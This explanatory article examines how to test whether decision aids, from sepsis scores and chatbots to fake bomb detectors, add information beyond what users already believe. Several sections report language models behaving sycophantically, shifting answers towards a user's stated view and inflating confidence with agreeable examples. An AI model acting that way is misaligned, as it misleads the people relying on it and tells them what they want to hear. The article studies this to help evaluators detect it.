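# Telling whether an AI decision aid adds information or only ratifies what its users already believed

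## What it means for a decision aid to add information

A decision aid is a device, score or model that a person consults before deciding something. Hospitals use scores that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Guards at checkpoints carry detectors. Doctors, officials and private individuals ask questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People consult these aids because they expect to learn something about the case in front of them. But an aid's output may only repeat what the user already believed, and such an aid can still have a good record and satisfied users. Researchers in medicine, forensic science, economics and computer science have encountered this problem and developed a number of ways to detect it.

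### The outcome, the prior view and the output

Let Y be the outcome that the decision depends on, such as whether a patient has sepsis or whether a box holds explosives. H is the user's prior view, meaning what they believed about the case before seeing the aid's output, and A is that output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three letters.

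The aid adds information if A still helps to predict Y for someone who already knows H, that is, if P(Y | H, A) differs from P(Y | H) in at least some cases. For example, all the patients whom a doctor thought "probably septic" can be split by the aid's output. If sepsis is equally common in each group, and the same holds at every other level of the doctor's suspicion, the aid has added no information, however often it was right.

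An aid ratifies when its output follows the user's prior view and gives the user no further information about the case. An output can also add nothing without following the user's view, as with a coin toss. Amin and colleagues describe a system that mainly summarises the X-ray an expert is already looking at. Such a system could help a layperson, but the expert already has most of the information it provides. How much information an aid adds therefore always depends on the user, and an aid that adds a lot for a junior doctor may add almost nothing for a consultant.

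How finely the evaluator records H also matters. Suppose a doctor writes "yes" both for a patient she is almost sure is ill and for one she thinks is barely more likely than not to be ill. An aid that infers her certainty from her notes will then seem to add information to the "yes", when it is only returning a part of her view that the evaluator didn't record.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

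Suppose a user answers a long run of yes-or-no questions. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and the user gets 80% right, with errors equally common in both directions. Aid 1 copies the user's answer. It is therefore also right 80% of the time, and it adds nothing. Aid 2 is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the user's: it is as likely to fail on a question the user got right as on one the user got wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the user and aid 2 would produce these results:

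| | Aid 2 right | Aid 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 560 | 240 |
| User wrong | 140 | 60 |

They agree on 620 questions (62%), and the user is right on 90% of those. They disagree on 380 (38%), and the user is right on only 63% of those. Of the user's 200 errors, 140 are among the disagreements. A user who rechecked 380 questions would find about 76 errors by choosing the questions at random and 140 by choosing the disagreements. Aid 1 never disagrees, so it can't help the user choose which questions to recheck.

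Even when aid 2 disagrees with the user, the user is still more likely to be right than wrong. A user who must answer without a second look should therefore stick to their first answer every time, and will still score 80%. Aid 2 does add information about Y, but the value of that information depends on what the user can do with it and must be calculated separately.

The assumption of independent errors is also generous. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on 3,957 questions, from tasks that included checking facts and spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. The panels were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, compared with the roughly 22% expected if their errors had been independent.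 The errors overlapped a good deal, but far from completely, and someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have been right on 78.0%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) likewise found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when they forecast events and the results of social science studies.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that held accuracy nearly constant and varied the added information. The researchers asked 421 people to guess house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One model used only four features that participants could easily interpret, such as the year of construction and the living area. The other also used two features disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature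 Y", so that participants could make little sense of them. The researchers added noise to the second model's inputs to bring its accuracy down to the level of the first, and the average errors were 14.51% and 14.30%. The model with the disguised features cut people's error by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, a small gap with slightly overlapping margins of error. The gap widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when the display also highlighted the features through which the model had most to add to people's own guesses. Two models with almost the same accuracy thus helped the same kind of user by different amounts, though the researchers had designed the task to produce such a difference.

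Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning is right 90% of the time but gives no information about which days will be wet. A low base rate can also hide an aid's usefulness. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system that each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A flag from either alone puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%. Flags from both put it at 83.1% if their errors are independent. If the system just copied the doctor, the chance would still be 6.5% when both flagged a patient.

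Evaluators of risk scores often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a junk message above a genuine one in a spam filter. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But like accuracy, the AUROC compares A with Y and leaves out H. Aid 1, the copy, again comes out ahead, with an AUROC of 0.8 to aid 2's 0.7.

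### Agreement, satisfaction and technical appearance

Users rarely have accuracy figures for their own cases, so they judge an aid by other signs, the most persuasive being whether it agrees with them. *What's the Difference?*, a 2026 study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, cites earlier work in which advice that matched people's first judgement made them more certain than advice that did not. Becoming more certain is sensible when the source is independent. Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for treating the aid as independent when it draws on the same evidence as the user. A user who took aid 1 for an independent source with an 80% record would think each answer they agreed on was 94% likely to be right, when the true figure was still 80%.

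*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an aid can make users more confident without adding information, even when everything it tells them is true. In the paper's argument, a rational learner tells a chatbot about a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example of the kind the hypothesis would produce. The learner mistakes the example for a fresh observation of the world and becomes more confident, and the next example has the same effect. But the chatbot based its examples on the hypothesis, so they provide no evidence about whether it is correct.

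The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received further triples from a chatbot. In one group, the researchers told the chatbot to offer triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule. For example, someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8-10-12. Only 8.4% of this group found the rule, while confidence rose by 9.5 points. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found it and confidence rose by 5.4 points. In a third group, the chatbot offered random even numbers, chosen without regard to the guess, and 29.5% found the rule while confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out of this group than out of the others, which may make its result look somewhat better than it should,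 but the gap between its success rate and theirs is wide.

Agreement also affects how carefully people check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) mathematically models a company that wants its assistant to look reliable. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what the user already believes, even though agreement itself earns it nothing. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating away from the user's view. The result is theoretical and takes the checking habit as given, but it suggests that users who let agreeable answers pass unchecked give companies a reason to supply more of them.

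User satisfaction is no better a guide. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view its user has expressed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions, from strict accuracy to strong sycophancy, and tested each version against a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version lowest for satisfaction, at 3.76 out of 5. The unmodified model scored 4.41, and the most sycophantic version scored about half a point higher than the accurate one. A buyer who relied on these ratings would have ranked the accurate version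 last, although the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone.

In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted them more, and came away more convinced that they were in the right. Users also can't be relied on to notice sycophancy. When novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) fixed faulty machine-learning programs, strongly sycophantic help led to poor results, and most participants said they had not noticed the sycophancy. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical aids should consider more than trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

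A technical appearance is even weaker evidence that an aid adds information. Police forces and armies have bought fake bomb detectors that had a handle and an aerial. Software can look technical by showing a risk of "73.4%", a heat map or a paragraph of reasons. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, including their trust in wrong recommendations. The 73.4% figure adds information only if, among patients the doctor judged alike, those with that score fare differently from those with another score.

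### Ratification and automation bias

When a user and an aid reach the same answer, the aid may have followed the user, which is ratification, or the user may have followed the aid and discounted evidence against its answer, which is automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician acts on wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the aid did not prompt them.

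Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so the readers' opinions could not have influenced them, which rules out ratification.

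Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who could consult error-free advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

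The two problems call for different remedies. An aid that causes automation bias may carry plenty of information, and its users need help in judging when to reject it. A ratifying aid adds no information, so even a user who weighs its output perfectly gains nothing from it. The final decisions look the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know whether the user's judgement changed to match the output or the output was shaped by the user's judgement. For automation bias, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure that counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to a wrong output. This works only if the evaluator records H before the user sees A. For ratification, the evaluator has to find out whether a different H would have led to a different A.

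### Blind and counterfactual tests

One way to test whether an aid adds information is to keep the answer from anyone who could pass it to the aid. A test is blind if the person judging does not know the right answer, and double-blind if nobody present knows it. Suppose someone claims she can taste whether coffee is decaffeinated. The test is blind if she cannot see which pot her cup came from, and double-blind if the friend who hands her the cup does not know either and so cannot reveal the answer by smiling.

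In a counterfactual test, the evaluator changes one thing about the case, keeps everything else the same, including what the person knows, and runs the aid again to see whether its answer changes. Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with an example in which a user asks an assistant about the evidence on intermittent fasting and adds that it is supposed to be really helpful. The assistant agrees that the evidence is encouraging. Another user asks the same question but calls fasting mostly a fad, and the assistant replies that scepticism is justified, since studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. The research is the same in both conversations, and only the user's opinion differs. The two replies do not directly contradict each other, because fasting could help people lose weight and still do no better than an ordinary diet. Someone who saw only one of the conversations would have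 little reason to suspect that the user's opinion had shaped the reply.

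## Tracing how the user's belief can reach the answer

Before running any such test, an evaluator can do a desk audit to identify where the user's opinion could enter the answer, using only the aid's documentation, some past cases and a conversation or two with the people who use it. The audit can show how an opinion could reach the answer, but usually not that one did, so it is mainly useful for deciding which experiments to run.

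The user's opinion can enter through the aid's data, the wording of the question, or the user's choice of which answer to keep. In the fasting example, it was in the question, where anyone reading the conversation could have seen it. An opinion is much harder to spot in hospital records.

### The input data

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, to see whether bacteria grow from the patient's blood, and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. She may start antibiotics before either result is back. The hospital's electronic record stores each order with a timestamp. A model that uses the record can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, and its score will then rise because the doctor is worried. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that some of the model's inputs exist only because someone already suspected the outcome.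 The orders record H, the user's prior view, so a score that depends on them returns part of H to the doctor.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call medical data clinician-initiated if it exists because of a clinician's decision, such as a prescription, a referral or an order for a non-routine test. The category excludes routine orders and direct measurements of the body. A single blood test can supply both kinds of data, since ordering it in the middle of the night reflects a doctor's concern, while the resulting count reflects the patient's blood. The paper cites earlier research in which patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours, so in that comparison the hour of the test predicted survival better than its result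 did.

To test how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from clinicians' actions, the researchers used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill lists what the hospital did, such as an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray or an aspirin tablet, but contains no test results, blood pressures or notes. One model received only demographic data, and another also received details available on admission, such as whether the patient came through the emergency department. A third added all the charges from the first calendar day. Its AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published benchmark model with access to full records. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for stays of a week or more.

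The comparison is loose. The benchmark came from about 216,000 other patients at two hospitals, and the billing model was at a disadvantage because it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night. The billing model also used information that didn't come from clinicians' judgement. Age predicts death in hospital whatever the doctor thinks, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the benchmark's predictive signal. The 0.89 therefore overstates how much a model can learn from doctors' suspicions. It also doesn't prove that the benchmark model relied on those suspicions, because two models can rank patients about equally well using different evidence. The score is more useful as a minimum standard. If a model with full records can't beat a model with only the bills on the same patients, nobody has shown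 that it adds information beyond what the doctors' actions reveal.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could mislead. A doctor orders a test because she fears a condition with a poor outlook. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because she ordered the test. The same model could be useful to a manager who is planning next week's staffing and has not seen the patients and doesn't know what the doctors suspect.

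The Epic sepsis model allowed researchers to look for leakage in an aid that was already in wide use in US hospitals. Epic Systems, a company in Wisconsin that sells electronic record software, built the model to warn of sepsis before it sets in. It calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. The researchers represented each stay by its highest score and repeated the evaluation with less and less of the record:

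| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, when a prediction comes too late. Evaluators usually stop counting scores when the patient meets the formal criteria, as in the middle row. But in 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then. Kamran and colleagues treated the first such order as a sign that someone had recognised the problem, and found that up to that point the model ranked patients no better than chance.

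They also applied the cut-off to one kind of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids, and 0.53 for scores from before the order for a blood culture. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the pattern is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion.

The Epic model's worse performance before treatment could reflect the smaller amount of data available early in a stay, which would hurt any model. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar amounts of data. In every group, the Epic model still did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew. They also built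 a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off back to the first sign of treatment, the baseline model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15.

This answers only part of the objection. If a model without any orders lost 0.09, the difficulty of predicting earlier could explain more than half of the Epic model's loss, and leakage perhaps the rest. That division is rough, because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores may also contain some human suspicion. A doctor deciding whether to consult the model doesn't need to know the cause, though an engineer trying to repair it would. The 0.47 is enough to show that the score did not pick out patients with sepsis before doctors had acted.

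The cut-off test also doesn't show whether the score adds information once a doctor suspects sepsis. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture doesn't know the result yet, and a score might help her tell which of the patients she suspects really have sepsis. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare patients for whom doctors had placed the same orders at the same stage, and check whether those with higher scores had sepsis more often. The AUROC of 0.87 can't settle this, because it also reflects how well the model ranks patients whom doctors suspected of having sepsis above patients nobody was worried about.

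Both studies are now out of date. In 2021, Epic objected to an earlier critical evaluation from the same hospital, saying the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. Choosing a different alert threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, but retraining the model on local patients might have. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the older version, and a 2026 study has since examined the Epic model in use.

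The methods have aged better than the figures. An evaluator can begin by listing the aid's inputs and asking who created each one, and whether it would exist if nobody had suspected anything. For a sepsis score, part of the list might look like this:

| Input | Source | Can it carry the doctor's suspicion? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Registration desk | No |
| Temperature from a scheduled check | Ward routine | Hardly |
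| Temperature from an extra check at night | Worried nurse or doctor | Yes, through its timing |
| Antibiotic order | Doctor | Yes |
| Lactate result | Laboratory | The value doesn't, but its presence does |
| Admission note | Doctor | Yes, often in plain words |

If the developers remove the lactate order from the inputs but leave the result, the model can still learn from the fact that someone asked for the test.

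The evaluator can then train a baseline model on the user-created inputs alone and test it on the same cases as the aid. If the aid does no better than this baseline, the test gives no evidence that it offers more than a summary of what its users were already doing. Comparing this baseline with a second one, trained only on age, sex and similar facts, shows how much of the first one's success depended on information from the users.

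For the time cut-off, the evaluator discards every score recorded after the first sign of suspicion. A hospital needs only scores and times to do this, so it can do it even if the manufacturer keeps the model secret. But an order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. The cut-off comes too late if the doctor had been worried for an hour before she ordered anything, which makes the aid look better than it is, and too early if she orders a lactate test for everyone with a fever, which makes it look worse. Moving the cut-off an hour or two in each direction shows how much the result depends on it. An insurer could apply the same method to software that flags suspicious claims, where the leak might be a note that a colleague has asked for more documents.

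### The wording of the question

A chatbot's user writes much of the input, and her expectations can shape the question even when she states no opinion in it. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which research and museum grants to cancel, and the lawsuits that followed made their prompt, spreadsheets and testimony public.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports scholars and institutions such as archives and museums. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each grant awarded since January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending, arrived at the agency.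 According to the federal judge in the case, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, one of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. A list of the court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, includes a further instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description" (ACLS, 2026). Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

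Fox did not state in the prompt what he hoped to find, but his wording favours a yes. The words "at all" mean that even the slightest connection to DEI counts. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term, so he had no standard for judging an answer wrong. The prompt did not allow ChatGPT to answer that the connection was slight or that the description was too short to tell. It also required the verdict before the explanation, which encourages an explanation that justifies the verdict rather than one that gives the reason for reaching it.

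ChatGPT answered yes for a museum of fine metalwork, the digitisation of old Boston Pops radio concerts and an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarised the project and added "#DEI" without naming any connection. According to the plaintiffs' account of the case, ACLS (2026), DOGE also flagged grants for improving heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, although the agency's leaders conceded that these had nothing to do with DEI.

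McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the low bar set by the words "at all" could account for many of the answers. For example, the description of a whaling museum's new pavilion contained the word "inclusive", which a literal-minded reader could take as grounds for a yes, though the plastics history gives no similar grounds.

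An evaluator would also have had an unusually good record of the user's prior view. Before he first met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". In a spreadsheet, he had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective. An evaluator could have compared this spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers to see how often the model picked out the grants Fox already objected to, and how it treated the rest.

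The reported share of flagged grants, 1,057 out of 1,163, combines counts of different things. Fox's spreadsheet has descriptions in rows 2 to 1,163, which makes 1,162 grants, as ACLS also reports. The 1,057 is McMahon's count of the grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and terminated for that reason. DOGE's final lists merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, and according to the exhibit list, Fox simply marked every grant the staff had flagged as DEI. ChatGPT may therefore never have answered yes for some of the 1,057, so the resulting 91% is not its rate of yes answers. According to the plaintiffs, ChatGPT's list replaced the staff's own list, while McMahon found that DOGE combined the two. In both accounts, a staff rating of "not applicable" did not protect a grant.

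The government defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. Its lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to extract relevant context from the descriptions. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the lawyers' argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

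On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, but did not require it to pay out the grant money immediately. The ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified the grants correctly, so it does not show how accurate the model was.

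Fox could have obtained such a measure in an afternoon with known-negative items, cases that everyone agrees in advance should get a no. He might have written 50 descriptions of boiler replacements and roof repairs, and 50 of programmes whose stated purpose was to promote DEI, and mixed them in with the real grants. Suppose ChatGPT had answered yes to 49 of the 50 DEI programmes and to 44 of the 50 repairs. A yes would then have been only 1.11 times as likely for a DEI grant as for any other (0.98 divided by 0.88). For a grant with a 30% chance of being about DEI, a yes would have raised that chance to 32%. If ChatGPT had instead answered yes to 45 of the programmes and only 5 of the repairs, a yes would have raised the chance from 30% to 79%.

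Choosing known-negative items also requires the user to define the term, because nobody can agree on which items are negative without a definition. The metalwork museum and the Roman laws can't replace known-negative items. These examples appear in the judgment because they are striking, and an evaluator can't calculate an error rate from examples that someone picked out afterwards for being wrong.

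Fox could also have reversed the question and asked, with the same instructions, "Is the following entirely unrelated to DEI?" If ChatGPT was responding to the grant, its answer should have changed:

| "Does it relate at all to DEI?" | "Is it entirely unrelated to DEI?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently classed as related |
| No | Yes | Consistently classed as unrelated |
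| Yes | Yes | Agrees with whatever the question suggests |
| No | No | Rejects whatever the question suggests |

If the model had often answered yes to both the original question and its reverse, that would have supported McMahon's suspicion. But consistent answers would not have shown that the prompt was sound. A model could class a new boiler as related to DEI because the museum it heats serves a diverse public, and then consistently deny that the boiler is entirely unrelated. The reversed question detects a tendency to agree, but only the known-negative items would show that the threshold for "related" was too low. Replacing "DEI" with another subject, such as farming or the navy, would show whether "at all" produces a yes on almost any topic. Researchers have also measured how much language models change their answers when the user states a view outright.

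### The choice among answers

Even if the aid never receives the user's view, its output can match that view because the user decides which answers count. At the NEH, a no from ChatGPT had little effect, and for most grants its answer probably made no difference. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that the explanations in the spreadsheet came from ChatGPT. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the explanation made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40. Only 1,057 of the terminated grants carried the DEI label, so hundreds lost their funding without it.

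According to the court record, Fox also accepted the staff's positive ratings as they stood and asked ChatGPT only about the grants they had rated "not applicable". A procedure like this can add grants to the list but never remove any. Even if ChatGPT had said yes at random 30% of the time, it would have added about 30% of those grants to the list, each with a written explanation.

A user who can ask the same question again has another way to get the answer she expects. Suppose an aid ignores the case and answers yes at random 30% of the time. A doctor who suspects a disease keeps asking until she gets a yes, and a colleague who doubts it keeps asking until he gets a no. The chance of five noes in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so within five tries she has an 83% chance of getting her yes, and by the same method he has a 99.8% chance of getting his no. Each then reports that the aid agreed, although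 it had no information about the patient or about what either of them thought.

Neither doctor has to be dishonest. Someone who gets an unexpected answer may reasonably think she worded the question badly, but she has no reason to try again when she gets the answer she expected. Cheng and Reshidi assume much the same habit in their model, where users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

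Repeated asking can also ruin a good aid. Suppose an aid answers yes for 80% of patients who have the disease and 30% of those who don't. What a yes is worth depends on how the user treats the five runs:

| What the user counts as a yes | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes on a single run | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| At least one yes in five runs | 99.97% | 83.2% | 1.2 |
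| At least three yeses in five runs | 94.2% | 16.3% | 5.8 |

A user who stops at the first yes loses most of the information in the aid's answers. If she completes all five runs and goes with the majority, she learns more than she would from a single run. These figures assume that the runs are independent. In practice, runs of one model on one question tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a majority vote improves on a single run by less than the table shows, and asking again in exactly the same words produces a yes less than 83% of the time. But users who try again usually change the wording, which makes the answers vary more.

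Some aids produce repeated answers without anyone asking. The Epic model calculated a new score every 20 minutes, and Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay because a single score above the threshold is enough to set off an alert. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis, long enough for about 800 scores, and 86 hours for the others, long enough for about 260. Longer stays give more chances of a high score, which may explain part of the AUROC of 0.87 for whole stays.

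The remedy for selective asking is to log every run, with its exact wording, time, model version and full answer. The user should enter her prior view before the first run and mark the answer she kept after the last. The software should do the logging, because people asked to log their own runs will tend to leave out those they regard as false starts. An evaluator can then compare the answers users kept with all the answers the aid gave. For the doctor who keeps asking until she gets a yes, about 30% of the logged answers would be yes, while her case notes would contain a yes for 83% of her patients.

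## Blind tests that exposed fake bomb detectors

A hand-held detector keeps no log, and its operator types nothing into it, so an evaluator has no inputs to trace. The operator's opinion can affect the answer only through the hand that holds the device. From the early 1990s, companies in the United States and Europe sold such detectors to police forces and armies to find explosives, drugs or people at a distance. Reyes-Galindo, in *Expertise side-lined*, traces the family from the Quadro Tracker, which a US court took off the market in 1996, through the DKL LifeGuard and the MOLE to the GT200 and the ADE 651.

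Physicists and engineers tested several of these devices by hiding something in one of a row of boxes. This is the simplest test for added information, because the operator has no evidence about which box it is in. H is therefore only a guess, and a score well above chance must come from either the device or a leak in the test.

### How the antenna follows its operator's expectation

The ADE 651 had a plastic handle, a telescopic antenna on a swivel, and a cable to a pouch on the operator's belt. The pouch held a card that supposedly tuned the device to TNT or some other substance. Sutherland (2014), in *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*, reports that the device was hollow, with no circuits or visible power source, and that the cards contained the tags shops use to deter shoplifters. The manufacturer said the device ran on static electricity, which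 users could generate by shuffling their feet.

The swivel turns very easily. When its axis is exactly upright, the antenna's weight does not pull the antenna to either side. If the hand tips the handle slightly, the antenna swings towards the lower side, as a door in a crooked frame swings open by itself. Without friction, a one-degree tilt would swing a uniform 40-centimetre antenna through a quarter turn in a little over two seconds. An American search-and-rescue volunteer who tried a DKL detector in 1998 found that it did nothing until the handle was tilted slightly, and then pointed in any direction the volunteer liked.

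People make movements this small without noticing them. In the ideomotor effect, thinking of a movement produces it, and the person feels as if the object moved on its own. The same effect moves the pointer on a Ouija board and a dowser's forked stick. An operator who suspects the car on the left tips the handle slightly to the left and mistakes the antenna's swing for a reading, so the output A is a copy of H.

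Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* describes a demonstration that an Iraqi general, Jehad al-Jabiri, gave to a *New York Times* reporter. The general put a grenade and a machine pistol on a desk. The ADE 651 did not react either time the reporter tried it, but it pointed at the weapons every time a policeman used it. Both men could see the weapons, so sight alone did not move the antenna. The policeman also expected it to move, or knew that the general expected it to.

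The operator may have tilted the antenna on purpose. A blind test works either way, because no operator, honest or not, can steer the antenna to a box he cannot identify. Some operators do seem to have been sincere. When engineers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories tested the MOLE in 2002, it scored perfectly while its operator could see where the explosive was, then fell to chance when he could not. According to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013), the operator was the only person who seemed surprised.

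An open demonstration therefore gives a buyer no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, because a working detector would pass it and so would an empty box held by someone who can see the target. It does rule out luck, though luck was never the likely explanation. The DKL operator found the right crate ten times out of ten in open trials, which someone guessing among five crates would do about once in 9.8 million sets of ten trials.

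### The double-blind protocol

The Mexican test of the GT200 is the best documented of these experiments. A judge had ordered the army to take part because soldiers claimed to have used the device to detect drugs and ammunition in a defendant's house from outside. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran the test on 21 October 2011 in an abandoned ballroom, 90 metres by 20, that belonged to the Mexican Academy of Sciences, and reported it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (2013). The sample was the evidence from the case: more than 1,600 capsules of a stimulant drug and four bullets. Two army officers who used the GT200 in their work operated it.

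The physicists first got the officers to agree to the test conditions. The officers inspected the room, the boxes and the sample, and asked for changes. One of them had a table of coffee and soft drinks removed and worried that people in neighbouring houses might be taking medicines that would confuse the detector. Both then signed a statement that the conditions were adequate and that the GT200 should be able to find the sample. If they had refused, the physicists would have ended the test and recorded that the device could not detect the sample under those conditions. The statement did not say how many hits would count as success. A stricter agreement would specify that and define a hit.

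The containers have to look alike, or the operator may choose one because of a visible difference, such as a crooked lid. The physicists used eight opaque cardboard boxes, which an officer placed himself, about six metres apart. The physicists then marked each box's position on the floor and the orientation of its lid.

The physicists then ran open trials, in which everyone watched the sample go into a box. The GT200 found it in all four. They had planned eight but stopped when the operator said he was getting tired. They expected the device to succeed, and they wanted it to, because nobody could then blame a later failure in the same room on the boxes, the plastic bag, the walls or the presence of witnesses.

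The blind trials used coin tosses to choose the hiding place. Each box had a three-letter label, and three tosses picked one of the eight labels. People who choose hiding places themselves have habits, such as avoiding the end boxes or never using the same box twice, and a searcher with similar habits can score above chance without a detector. Sandia's test of the DKL device used a random schedule instead of a coin, and the schedule stayed sealed until the test manager needed it.

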